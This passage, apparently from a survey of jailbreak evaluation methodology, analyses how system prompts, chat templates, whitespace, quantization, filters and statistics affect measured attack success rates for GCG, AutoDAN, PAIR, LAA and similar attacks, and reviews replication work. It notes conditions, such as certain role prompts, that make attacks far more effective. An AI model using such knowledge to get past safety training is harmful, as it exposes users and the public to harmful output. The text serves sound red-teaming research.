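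Standard setups for the same model can differ. *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) ran Llama 2 with its well-known safety prompt, which tells the model to be helpful "while being safe" and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Beyer and colleagues ran the model without a system prompt, which they describe as the recommended setup.

*Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks* gave Vicuna a system prompt that asks for helpful, detailed and polite answers and doesn't mention safety. Any difference in attack success rate between Llama 2 and Vicuna in that study therefore partly reflects their prompts. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) left every model's system prompt at its default, for fairness. This tests each model as supplied, but not under equal conditions.

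### Six versions of one GCG test

Beyer and colleagues measured how much such details matter by running GCG on Llama 3.1 8B under six setups. They used the same 100 HarmBench requests and 250 steps each time, and counted an attack on a request as successful if any suffix produced during the run worked. The first row is the reference setup, which uses Meta's template, a strict token filter and 16-bit weights. Each later row changes one thing in that setup.

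| Setup | ASR | Difference from reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 77% | – |
| Hugging Face's default template | 85% | +8 points |
| Token filter from nanoGCG | 78% | +1 point |
| Filter that allows non-ASCII characters | 73% | −4 points |
| 8-bit weights | 71% | −6 points |
| No system message | 47% | −30 points |

Beyer and colleagues consider all six setups genuine attempts that a careful researcher might make. Each row covers 100 requests, so chance could plausibly explain any of the differences from the reference except the last.

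The token filter is meant to reject suffixes that no user could type. The filter in nanoGCG converts each suffix to text, tokenizes that text again, and keeps the suffix only if the tokens are unchanged. It misses suffixes whose end the tokenizer would merge with the text that follows, as well as some control tokens that developers added to the tokenizer later. The strict filter rejects both. Here the looser filter raised the ASR by only one point, so impossible suffixes probably contributed little to GCG's success on this model. Allowing non-ASCII characters, such as accented or non-Latin letters, gave GCG more tokens to choose from but did not help it.

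Quantization stores the model's weights less precisely, using fewer bits, which saves memory but slightly changes the model's calculations. The 8-bit model's ASR was six points lower than the reference. Beyer and colleagues describe it as 14% lower, but they compare it with the Hugging Face row, which also uses a different template.

Even a real drop of six points wouldn't show that quantization makes a model safer, because GCG may search less well on a compressed model. Researchers could separate the two explanations by finding suffixes on the 16-bit model and testing them on the 8-bit one. An attacker could do the same if a company served a compressed version of an open model.

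Removing the system message had by far the largest effect, making the attack less successful. Beyer and colleagues take this as a reason to follow the developer's instructions about system prompts, but they don't explain the drop. One possibility is that GCG pushes the model toward a fixed, compliant opening that is less natural without the system message.

### Invisible whitespace

Llama 2's answers start with a whitespace token. The tokenizer doesn't add this token to the target opening automatically, even with the correct template, so the attack code has to insert it. In Beyer and colleagues' test, omitting it cut GCG's ASR from 91% to 63%.

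If the target opening omits the whitespace token that the model normally produces first, GCG tries to make the model start directly with a word such as "Sure". To do this, it must make the whitespace token unlikely, which is much harder than making an ordinary word unlikely. The whitespace disappears when software converts the answer to readable text, so an experimenter who reads the answers won't see the problem. Beyer and colleagues advise developers to compare the model's answers with the target opening token by token.

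This mistake weakens the attack but leaves the model unchanged. Whitespace in the model's input can also change how the model behaves. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) reports that adding one space to the end of the chat template raised the ASR of some models, especially Vicuna and MPT, an older open model. In the affected models, the space usually changed the most probable first token, and the 100 most probable first tokens with and without the space had little overlap. Other models' predictions stayed much the same, so a stray space could change the results for one model in a table but not another.

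Different whitespace can also make a model refuse more. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested a model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and supplied the first word of its answer. Changing only the whitespace before that word raised refusals of unsafe requests from 38.3% to 81.9% and cut harmful answers from 42.4% to 0.2%. Safety training may make chat models less sensitive to whitespace, but the Vicuna result shows that it doesn't always remove the effect.

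### When a system prompt lowers the success rate

In Beyer and colleagues' GCG test, the ASR was higher with a system message than without one. Xu, Liu and Liu (2024), in *Bag of Tricks*, found the opposite for system prompts that tell the model to answer safely. They ran AutoDAN and PAIR on five models with and without such a prompt:

| Target model | AutoDAN, no safety prompt | AutoDAN, safety prompt | PAIR, no safety prompt | PAIR, safety prompt |
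|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 90% | 64% | 68% | 32% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 88% | 60% | 42% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 82% | 88% | 60% |

The safety prompt lowered the ASR in all ten comparisons, but the size of each drop is less certain. For example, PAIR's ASR on Llama 2 without the safety prompt is 16% in these comparisons but 8% in the paper's comparison of model sizes.

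Papers on different attacks also differ in whether they used a safety prompt. Of the nine papers that Xu and colleagues list, three used one, including the GCG paper, five used one in only some tests, and the AutoDAN paper didn't use one. Comparing GCG's published success rate on Llama 2 with AutoDAN's therefore gives AutoDAN an advantage.

The two studies' results can differ in direction because their system prompts have different purposes. A safety prompt contains instructions to refuse harmful requests. Beyer and colleagues included a system message to follow the developer's instructions, not to make the model safer. They also used a different attack and a newer Llama model, so their result doesn't show that GCG would work against a safety prompt. A cleaner test would compare GCG's results on one model with no system prompt, with a neutral prompt and with a safety prompt.

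Xu and colleagues also replaced each model's own template with a generic one. This raised the ASR in five of ten comparisons and lowered it in the other five. For instance, AutoDAN's ASR rose from 14% to 68% on Llama 3 8B but fell from 86% to 74% on Mistral 7B. Xu and colleagues conclude that the original template makes models more robust, but their results support this only for some models.

### Prompts that have nothing to do with safety

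Park and colleagues kept the model and the attack text fixed and changed only the system prompt. They used five system prompts to put the model in different "operational states", their term for the condition that earlier context creates in a model. Each prompt describes a personality based on one of the "Big Five" traits that psychologists use, and none mentions harmful requests. They compared each state with the model's standard setup.

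The experiment covered seven open models, three attacks (PAIR, AutoDAN and LAA) and 50 AdvBench requests. The researchers generated each attack prompt once under the standard setup, then sent the same text to the model in all six states. They used temperature 0 and counted an answer as a success only if a GPT-4 judge scored it 10 out of 10. The table shows five of the 21 combinations of model and attack.

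| Attack and target model | Standard | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA, Llama 2 7B | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
| AutoDAN, Llama 2 7B | 16% | 16% | 16% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| LAA, Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |
| AutoDAN, Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 58% | 42% | 36% | 2% | 48% |
| LAA, Vicuna 7B | 96% | 98% | 94% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

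The effect of a personality prompt can vary with the attack and the model. The conscientious prompt raised LAA's ASR on Llama 2 7B by 56 points but didn't change AutoDAN's. On Llama 3.1, it lowered the ASR of both attacks. Requests without an attack had a 0% ASR in every state, so the personality prompts changed the result only in combination with an attack.

Park and colleagues report that at least one personality prompt raised the ASR in 18 of the 21 combinations. The effect is less general than this count suggests, because they compared the highest of five rates with a single standard rate. In nine of the 18 cases, the increase was 2 to 4 percentage points, or one or two requests out of 50. The other nine increases ranged from 6 to 56 points. Some decreases were similarly large, such as AutoDAN's fall from 54% to 2% on Llama 3.1.

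#### Ordinary role prompts

Personality descriptions are unusual system prompts, so the researchers also tested 15 role prompts picked at random from a filtered public collection, such as prompts telling the model to act as an English tutor or a data analyst. On Llama 2 7B, all 15 raised LAA's ASR from the standard 2% to between 10% and 86%, with a median of 60%. On Llama 2 13B, the standard rate was 14% and the role prompts gave 4% to 64%. The prompt for a front-end developer raised the 7B model's rate to 68% but lowered the 13B model's to 6%.

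Every system prompt raised the ASR on Llama 2 7B, so having a system prompt at all may matter as much for this model as what the prompt says. A meaningless system prompt of similar length would be a useful control.

On the larger model, the content of the personality prompt clearly matters, but so does its wording. Park and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each prompt and measured LAA's ASR again. The five traits kept the same order, with openness highest and agreeableness lowest, and trait explained about 74% of the variation between prompts. The original agreeable prompt gave an ASR of 6%, below the standard 14%, but its paraphrases averaged 18.4%. The paraphrase results therefore don't support the conclusion that the agreeable prompt protects this model.

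#### Does the largest change hold up?

The rise from 2% to 58% on Llama 2 7B was similar in a larger test. On all 520 AdvBench requests, LAA's ASR was 1.5% in the standard state and 53.9% with the conscientious prompt. But on two other collections, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench, LAA's ASR was 0% in all six states.

The judge probably doesn't explain this gap. The researchers used a word list to judge responses for the two other collections, but a word list also gave 56% for the conscientious prompt on the 50 AdvBench requests. The different mix of requests doesn't fully explain the gap either, because JailbreakBench overlaps with AdvBench. An unreported difference in how the researchers ran the attack could be responsible. Until someone explains the zeros, the 56-point rise is good evidence about AdvBench but weak evidence about harmful requests in general.

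The results for Llama 3.1 are more consistent. The extraverted prompt lowered LAA's ASR from 90% to 38% on AdvBench, from 97% to 69% on MaliciousInstruct and from 90% to 60% on JailbreakBench.

An attacker who knows the system prompt might tailor the attack to it. Park and colleagues tried this by running LAA's search with each personality prompt in place, and no rate changed by more than 12 points. But on average 80% of the suffixes were identical to those from the standard search, so the test mostly repeated the same attack. A search that responds more to the prompt could do better.

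#### One number for sensitivity to prompts

Park and colleagues propose reporting a State Sensitivity Indicator (SSI) alongside the ASR:

SSI = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the ASR across states)

For LAA on Llama 2 7B, the six rates average 24% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (0.20), so SSI is 0.60. A score of 1 means the prompt makes no difference. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have almost the same standard ASR under LAA (88% and 90%), but their SSI scores are 0.88 and 0.62.

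SSI doesn't indicate whether a model is safe, since a model that always refuses and one that always complies both score 1. It also depends on which prompts the experimenters choose. Replacing the personality prompts with the 15 role prompts lowers SSI for Llama 2 13B from 0.80 to 0.68. Park and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established which prompts best represent real use. The separate rates are more informative, because a developer can look for the prompts closest to those in its own product.

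### Answer length and context length

Experimenters usually limit how many tokens the target model may write. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found that changing this limit can change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% when answers are scored using a word list. Earlier papers had not standardized the limit, so *HarmBench* fixes it at 512 tokens.

Suppose a model starts with two compliant sentences and then refuses. A short output limit would cut the answer off before the refusal, so a word list of refusal phrases would count it as a success. A longer limit would include the refusal, and the same answer would count as a failure. With greedy decoding, raising the limit only adds text to the end of the answer, so it can add refusal phrases but can't remove any. The ASR measured with a word list can therefore fall as the limit rises, but it can't increase.

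Scores from a judge that looks for harmful content can move in the other direction, because a cut-off answer may stop before the useful details and a longer one may include them. The length limit could therefore widen or narrow the gap between two judges' results, even though both score the same answers.

Two years after *HarmBench*, Beyer and colleagues still found no consistent standard for answer length. Some papers fix the number of tokens that the target model writes, while others fix the number that the judge reads. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* used a maximum of 1,024 tokens, twice HarmBench's limit. Beyer and colleagues argue for judging the full answer, because users normally see all of it. In their own experiments, however, PAIR's target could write only 256 tokens per answer during the search. A search with such a limit may reject a prompt that would have produced a harmful answer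 if the target could have written more.

A model's context length limits the combined length of the prompt and the answer. Nguyen and colleagues set it to 2,048 tokens for Llama 2 and Vicuna, which is ample for a short request, but one of their attacks puts 20 example dialogues before each request. If the dialogues averaged 100 tokens, they would fill nearly all of that space, which could have contributed to the attack's low ASR. They also applied a penalty for repeating recent words to these two models but not to the third model.

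### Hosted models

The company that runs a hosted model controls many of these settings. Mazeika and colleagues avoided closed models as judges because such models can "change under the hood without warning" and may be unavailable a year later. The same problem affects target models. A likely example is the fall in GCG's success rate to about 5% on OpenAI's models after JailbreakBench published its attack prompts.

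Naming an exact version reduces this uncertainty. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* specifies the GPT-4o release of November 20, 2024, so a reader knows which model the researchers intended to test. But a company can change the hidden system prompt or the filters that check requests and answers without changing the model's version.

Filters also change what the ASR measures. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish defenses inside the model from those around it, and describe filtering as the most common defense in deployed products. Suppose a hosted model complies with half of attacked requests, but a filter blocks 80% of the harmful answers, so the ASR is 10%. An open model with no filter that complied with 30% of requests would look three times as vulnerable, even though its training prevents a larger share of harmful answers.

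The 10% figure correctly describes the risk from the hosted product at that moment, but it would be misleading as evidence about the model's safety training or the risk if someone stole the weights. Outside researchers usually can't turn the filter off, so they can't measure how much of the protection comes from it. They can repeat the same prompts on several dates, which would at least show that something had changed.

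### Deployment settings and implementation errors

Differences in settings aren't always mistakes. A setting is a legitimate test condition if a real system could run that way and a real attacker could send the same input. The table applies this rule to the settings in this section.

| Setting | Legitimate test condition | Implementation error |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A product uses that prompt, or none | Software adds or drops a prompt without the experimenter's knowledge |
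| Chat template | A product uses that template, even if the developer recommends another | The search uses one template and the final test another by accident |
| Whitespace | A product's template contains it | The attack aims for an opening that leaves out a token the model normally writes |
| Token filter | The suffix contains only tokens that typed text can produce | The suffix contains control tokens or impossible token sequences |
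| Number format | A company or user runs the model at that precision | The paper names a different precision from the one in the test |
| Answer length | The product has the same limit | The limit cuts off text that would change the verdict, though the product would show it |
| Filters | The product includes them | The paper attributes their effect to the model |

Hugging Face's default template for Llama 3.1 is a borderline case. It differs from the one Meta recommends, but many developers use it, so the 85% result may apply to their products better than the reference setup's 77%. Replacing a model's own template with a generic one is harder to defend unless some product does the same.

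Implementation errors can bias the attack success rate in either direction. The missing whitespace token made Llama 2 look safer than it was, while a loose token filter can make a model look more vulnerable by counting attacks that nobody could send. Averaging over correct and faulty setups would not cancel these errors, so experimenters should fix them before varying the legitimate settings.

The legitimate settings that matter most depend on what the attacker can change. Someone using a finished chatbot usually can't replace its system prompt, so the relevant success rate is the one under that product's own prompt. A customer who builds on the model through a developer's interface can often write the system prompt, and could choose the one that makes the attack work best. For LAA on Llama 2 7B, that attacker's success rate on the AdvBench requests would be at least 86%, not 2%.

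## How much of a difference could be chance?

Two experimenters who use identical settings can still get different attack success rates (ASRs), because they may draw different requests, sample different answers or start the attack from a different random seed. If an attack succeeds on half of all requests, the ASR measured on a sample of 50 will be off by at least ten percentage points about one time in five.

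### The interval around one rate

When n requests are independent random draws from a larger population, a measured rate p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% confidence interval. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true rate.

For 75 successes in 150 requests, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/150), or 4.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 42.0% to 58.0%. Beyer and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson method, which works from exact binomial probabilities, and get 41.7% to 58.3%.

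The approximation is worse for small tests and for rates near 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, simulated thousands of tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the approximate 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, another standard formula, and consider Clopper-Pearson intervals somewhat too wide.

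If an attack fails on all 50 requests, the approximate interval contains only 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7.1%. The true rate behind the earlier 0% results for plain requests to Llama 2, also from 50 requests, could therefore be several percent.

Even a large test with no harmful answers may reveal little about rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 harmless answers and no harmful ones are enough to reject a true harm rate of 1% at the 5% level. But 520 harmless answers, one for each AdvBench request, would occur 59% of the time if the true rate were 0.1% and 77% of the time if it were 0.05%, so that result barely distinguishes the two rates.

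### How large are published test sets?

Beyer and colleagues cite papers that used 40 to 159 requests, including those that introduced PAIR (100 requests) and Best-of-N (159). For each number of requests, the table gives the Clopper-Pearson interval for an attack that succeeds on about half of them.

| Requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 40 | 33.8% to 66.2% |
| 50 | 35.5% to 64.5% |
| 100 | 39.8% to 60.2% |
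| 159 | 42.3% to 58.3% |

These intervals are valid only if the requests were chosen at random. According to Beyer and colleagues, experimenters sometimes keep only part of a list to focus on harder requests or remove poor ones. The interval then doesn't apply to the full list, because a larger sample chosen in the same way would have the same bias.

Near-duplicate requests make the true uncertainty larger. Beyer and colleagues describe one collection with 20 requests that differ only in the harmful goal at the end. If a model responds to all 20 in the same way, they provide little more information than one request. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to correct the standard error for such groups. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

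A claim that one attack is stronger than another is usually meant to apply to requests beyond those tested, so the choice of test requests adds uncertainty. An experimenter who cares only about the tested requests can ignore that uncertainty.

### Comparing two attacks on 50 requests

Suppose attack A succeeds on 30 of 50 requests (60%) and attack B on 22 of 50 (44%). If each attack was tested on its own random set of 50 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the 16-point difference runs from about −3 to +35 points. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the attacks were equally good, is 0.11, so the result is inconclusive by the usual 5% standard.

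If both attacks used the same 50 requests, we can compare them request by request. Requests where both attacks succeed or both fail don't show which attack is better, so McNemar's test uses only those where exactly one succeeds. The test checks whether the split between A and B is more uneven than we would expect from coin tosses.

The totals of 30 and 22 can arise from very different overlaps between the requests A breaks and those B breaks. If A alone breaks 10 requests and B alone breaks 2, the exact p-value is 0.04. If A alone breaks 16 and B alone breaks 8, it is 0.15. A reader who has only the two success rates can't run this test, which is a good reason to publish the result for each request.

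In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), one defense lowered an attack's success rate from 74% to 65% over 300 attempts. In 43 attempts the attack succeeded only without the defense, and in 15 it succeeded only with the defense. McNemar's test, which compares paired outcomes, gives p = 0.0003 for this difference. An unpaired test on the same totals would give about 0.013.

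### How many requests does a comparison need?

A common target is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. The number of requests is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / d²

where d is the true difference and V is the variance of the difference on one request. For separate sets of requests, V is p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂). For a shared set, it is u − d², where u is the share of requests on which the attacks get different results. The last column assumes that u is 25%.

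| True success rates | Difference | Requests per attack, separate sets | Requests in a shared set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 5 points | 1,562 | 778 |
| 50% and 60% | 10 points | 385 | 189 |
| 50% and 70% | 20 points | 91 | 42 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many requests. None of the four published test sizes above is large enough to reliably detect a ten-point difference between attacks that succeed about half the time, even with pairing.

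Pairing helps because some requests are easier than others for almost any attack, and testing the attacks on the same requests removes that variation from the comparison. If the attacks' successes were unrelated, u would be about 50% in these examples and pairing would not help.

A difference of a given size is easier to detect when the two rates are both close to 0% or both close to 100%. Separating 5% from 10% takes about 432 requests per attack, compared with 1,562 for a five-point difference near 50%. But differences between well-protected models are often much smaller than five points. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,670 requests for each model, far more than the 520 in AdvBench or the 400 in HarmBench.

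### Was o1 better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both tests?

OpenAI's 2024 comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the section on judges described, also covered overrefusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The paper reported that o1 was better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues argue that the public datasets alone couldn't support this double claim. They estimated the counts from a chart and ran an unpaired test on each dataset:

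| Dataset | o1 correct | Claude correct | Unpaired p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, harmful requests | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.004 |
| XSTest, harmless requests that sound dangerous | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 0.12 |

The arithmetic is correct, but both models answered the same requests, so a paired test would be more suitable. The chart doesn't show which requests each model got wrong, but we can calculate the range of possible results.

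On StrongREJECT, o1 made 39 errors and Claude made 66. If the two models never failed on the same request, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.01, and any overlap would make it smaller. The difference is therefore statistically significant, but it disappeared when people judged the answers.

On XSTest, o1 wrongly refused 18 requests and Claude 28. The paired p-value depends on how many of the same requests both models refused. It would be 0.002 if Claude also refused all 18 of o1's, about 0.18 if they shared no refusals, and below 0.05 if they shared at least 13. Chance alone would produce about two shared refusals, but some XSTest requests probably confuse most models, which would increase the overlap.

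Beyer and colleagues are right that the published totals don't establish the double claim. They go too far in blaming the datasets, because a paired test on the answers to the same 250 requests might have been enough. The unpaired result doesn't show that the models were equally good. The 95% interval for the XSTest difference runs from about −1 to +9 points, where positive values favor o1. If each model were given a separate set of requests, detecting a true difference of four points at these rates would take about 816 requests per model. Beyer and colleagues suggest using the harmless part of CoCoNot, another public dataset, which has 1,306 requests.

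### Why repeated answers aren't new data points

Suppose an experimenter samples 100 answers to each of ten requests and treats the 1,000 labels as independent. A 50% success rate would seem to have a margin of error of about three points. But if five of the requests always succeed and five always fail, the extra answers to each request add no information, and the margin is about 31 points.

Miller separates the two sources of uncertainty. If x is a request's own success probability and σ² is the variance of a single label around it, the variance of the measured rate is

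(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

for n requests with K answers each. More answers shrink only the second term. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from one answer to four halves the variance, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The correct standard error comes from the n average scores, one for each request. A best-of-K rate also has one result per request, so its sample size is n however large K is.

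Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an attack similar to AutoDAN three times on each of 100 requests, using Vicuna as the target. The average correlation between two runs' results was 0.62. When n requests are each tried K times and the correlation between runs is ρ, the nK attempts give about as much information as nK/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones. Their 300 attempts were therefore equivalent to about 134 independent ones, and even an unlimited number of runs on the same 100 requests would be equivalent to only about 161.

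The reported 95% interval for the attack's 74% success rate is 69% to 79%, which assumes 300 independent attempts. But the three runs are correlated, so the interval for a claim about new requests is wider, about 67% to 81%. The defense's p-value of 0.0003 also treats the runs as independent, so it is probably too small.

Sampling more answers per question still helps when sampling noise is large. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) considers a coding test with 164 questions. The smallest statistically significant difference between typical models falls from 11 points to 8 when researchers compare the models question by question, and to 2–4 when they also average many answers per question. Jailbreak tests may gain less, because sampling more answers to the same prompt doesn't remove the randomness of the search that produced it.

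Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove sampling noise, even though greedy decoding needs only one answer per request. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, greedy decoding can make requests with probabilities above one half always succeed and those below it always fail. The variance between requests then triples, which cancels the reduction in sampling noise, and averaging more answers can no longer reduce the total variance.

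### Changing only the random seed

Attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN make random choices during the search, so a new seed can lead to a different prompt. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports GCG tests with five seeds and 100 attacked prompts on each of six models. The standard deviation of the safety rate across seeds reached 4.8 points. With that much variation, two runs would differ by at least seven points about 30% of the time, and publishing only the best of five runs would overstate the average attack success rate by about 5.6 points.

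Individual requests can vary more than the overall rate. With a 74% success rate and a correlation of 0.62 between runs, about 15 of Alotaibi and Ahmed's 100 requests would change between success and failure from one run to the next. Many of those changes would cancel out, so the overall rate would typically move by about four points. Most of the variation came from the search rather than the grading, since the labels had a correlation of 0.93 when the researchers graded the same answers twice by majority vote.

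The random seed can also change how a model answers a plain harmful request, without a jailbreak. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 of these requests to four models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% of requests received more than one label across the five seeds, depending on the model.

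Larsen warns that evaluators using different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. This can happen with a single request but is unlikely with an average over 876. Even if 24% of the requests each had an independent 50% chance of success, the overall success rate would have a standard deviation of only about 0.8 percentage points between runs. With 50 requests, it would be about 3.5 points.

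### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers

Larsen also found that labels changed for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0, even though greedy decoding makes no random choices, so the seed should not matter. All five answers were identical for 73% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 18% with Qwen 2.5 7B.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. If a computer rounds every result to three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

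A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of additions and therefore the rounding. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes this explanation to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. The same batch can give the same result every time, but a user can't control which other requests share it. The rounding usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

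*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that Qwen3-8B's answer to one prompt changed at token 58 when the server processed eight copies of the prompt together, but not with 32 or 128 copies. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also varies the hardware, comparing 12 combinations of graphics card type, number of cards and batch size. The accuracy of greedy answers varied between these combinations in common 16-bit formats, but hardly at all in 32-bit precision, which needs more memory.

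When Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 attacked prompts with greedy decoding, 6.3% of the answers changed, typically after about 450 identical characters. With many models, whether the answer will be a refusal is settled well before that point, so the verdict may stay the same. Some of Larsen's label changes also came from the judge, which ran at temperature 1. For 154 Qwen requests, all five answers were identical, yet the judge gave mixed labels to nine of those requests.

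*JailbreakBench* (2024) describes the randomness from graphics processors as usually negligible for local models. Ignoring it is reasonable when reporting an overall success rate, but not when claiming that one particular prompt always works.

### When a small test is enough

Beyer and colleagues also give reasons for using small datasets. A strong attack can require hundreds of thousands of model runs per request, so insisting on large datasets would slow research and exclude groups with little computing power. A small dataset can also show that a new approach works if the effect is large enough.

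*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compares two versions of an attack on the same 100 prompts. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rates were 68% and 21%, a gap that chance is very unlikely to explain (paired p = 6 × 10⁻¹²). Even 50 requests can be enough to show that a large gap is unlikely to be chance. In Nguyen and colleagues' first comparison on Vicuna, the rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%, and an unpaired 95% interval for the difference runs from about 13 to 51 points.

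That interval rules out chance as the whole explanation, but it leaves the size of the advantage very uncertain. It also covers only random variation, not the effect of changing the experimental settings, and the ranking reversed when the researchers changed the attacks' budgets.

Small tests also tend to exaggerate the differences they detect. Suppose two attacks truly succeed on 50% and 60% of requests, and many research groups each compare them on separate sets of 50. Only about 17% of the groups would find a significant advantage for the better attack, and those groups would all measure a gap of roughly 20 points or more. If only they published, readers would think the advantage was at least twice its true size.

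Beyer and colleagues propose that each dataset include a small fixed subset for quick experiments, and that researchers reserve the full set for a paper's main claims. A fixed subset would also allow paired comparisons between papers on the same requests, provided researchers publish the result for each request.

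## Do published attack results replicate?

Researchers can check a published attack success rate (ASR) in two ways. In a matched-setting replication, they rerun the attack with the original requests, target model, settings and judge, as far as they know them. In a common-settings test, they run several attacks under one new set of conditions. Only a matched-setting replication can show that a published figure was wrong. An attack that scores 90% in its own paper and 20% in a common-settings test may still replicate under its original settings, because the common-settings test may use a newer model or a stricter judge.

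### Thirty attacks rebuilt by AI agents

Jailbreak Foundry replicates 30 attacks from 26 papers under matched settings. Fang and colleagues had one AI agent turn each paper into a plan, a second write the code, and a third compare the code with the plan line by line. This took 28 minutes per attack on average. For 22 attacks, the agents could also read the official code, but they didn't run it. The researchers then tested each rebuilt attack on the requests and target model from its paper, usually with the same judge.

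The rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 percentage points above their published rates on average, but large gaps in opposite directions cancel out in that figure. The mean absolute gap was 5.9 points, and individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20. Eighteen attacks came within five points of the published rate, and six missed it by more than ten.

The paper gives the mean gap size as 5.7 points because three of its printed gaps don't match the rates beside them. Those gaps should be +1.8, not +1.2, for QueryAttack; −4.2, not −2.2, for RTS-Attack; and −9.5, not −6.3, for TrojFill. The table shows nine of the 30 results, including the largest gaps in each direction.

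| Attack | Target model | Published ASR | Rebuilt ASR | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | GPT-4o | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
| SATA-ELP | GPT-4o | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 |
| JailExpert | GPT-4 | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 |
| ReNeLLM | GPT-4 | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 |
| PAIR | GPT-4 | 62.0% | 64.0% | +2.0 |
| DeepInception | GPT-4 | 41.6% | 42.0% | +0.4 |
| TAP | GPT-4o | 94.0% | 86.0% | −8.0 |
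| SCP | GPT-4 | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| ISA | GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

Chance could explain much of the typical gap between a published rate and its rebuilt rate. Seventeen of the 30 rebuilt rates are even-numbered percentages, which suggests that many of the tests used 50 requests. If an attack's true rate is 80%, two independent tests of 50 requests will differ by about six points on average. Chance would explain less if the original papers used more requests, or if both tests used the same requests.

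The mean difference was near zero, but the 15 attacks with published rates of at least 90% came out 3.2 points lower on average in the reproductions, and the other 15 came out 3.7 points higher. A rate near 100% has more room to fall than to rise, and an unusually high result is often partly luck that a rerun won't repeat. The availability of code may also matter. The eight attacks that the agents built from the paper alone averaged 4.5 points below their published rates, while the 22 with official code averaged 2.0 points above. But six of those eight also had published rates of at least 90%, so these results can't fully separate the two explanations.

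### How the design affects the match

Fang and colleagues tested one main setting per paper, usually the one with the most recent GPT model in the paper's main results. A match in that setting doesn't show that the paper's results for other models would replicate. They also included only papers that used AdvBench or JailbreakBench requests, and only attacks that don't need the model's weights, which excludes GCG. They don't report whether the agents failed to rebuild any other attacks.

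For three attacks, Fang and colleagues also changed the judge, using GPT-4o where people had judged the original answers. The gaps for these attacks were ordinary, at −6.0, −4.2 and +2.0 points. But if GPT-4o was more lenient or stricter than the human judges, it could have hidden a difference in strength between the rebuilt attacks and the originals.

The most important design choice was an extra repair pass. If a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short of the published rate, a longer-running agent looked for the cause and changed the code. The researchers kept the new version only if its success rate was at least as high as before. Six attacks went through this pass, with a mean gap of −16.2 points before repair. Without the repairs, the mean gap over all 30 attacks would have been about −1.8 points instead of +0.26, and the mean absolute gap would have been 7.5 points instead of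 5.9.

Low results deserve a closer check because a bug in the code is more likely to weaken an attack than to strengthen it. But a rebuilt attack can also score too high, and the four attacks that beat their published rates by more than ten points received no such check. Fang and colleagues partly attribute SATA-MLM's 20-point gain to stronger retries and a more consistent choice of which word to hide, so their version is better described as an improved attack than as a replication.

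The counting rule could raise some rates too. The instructions for the coding agent exclude a request from the ASR when a call to a language model fails. If 72 of 100 requests succeed, 18 fail and 10 end in a technical error, the ASR is 80% under this rule, but it would be 72% in a paper that counted errors as failures.

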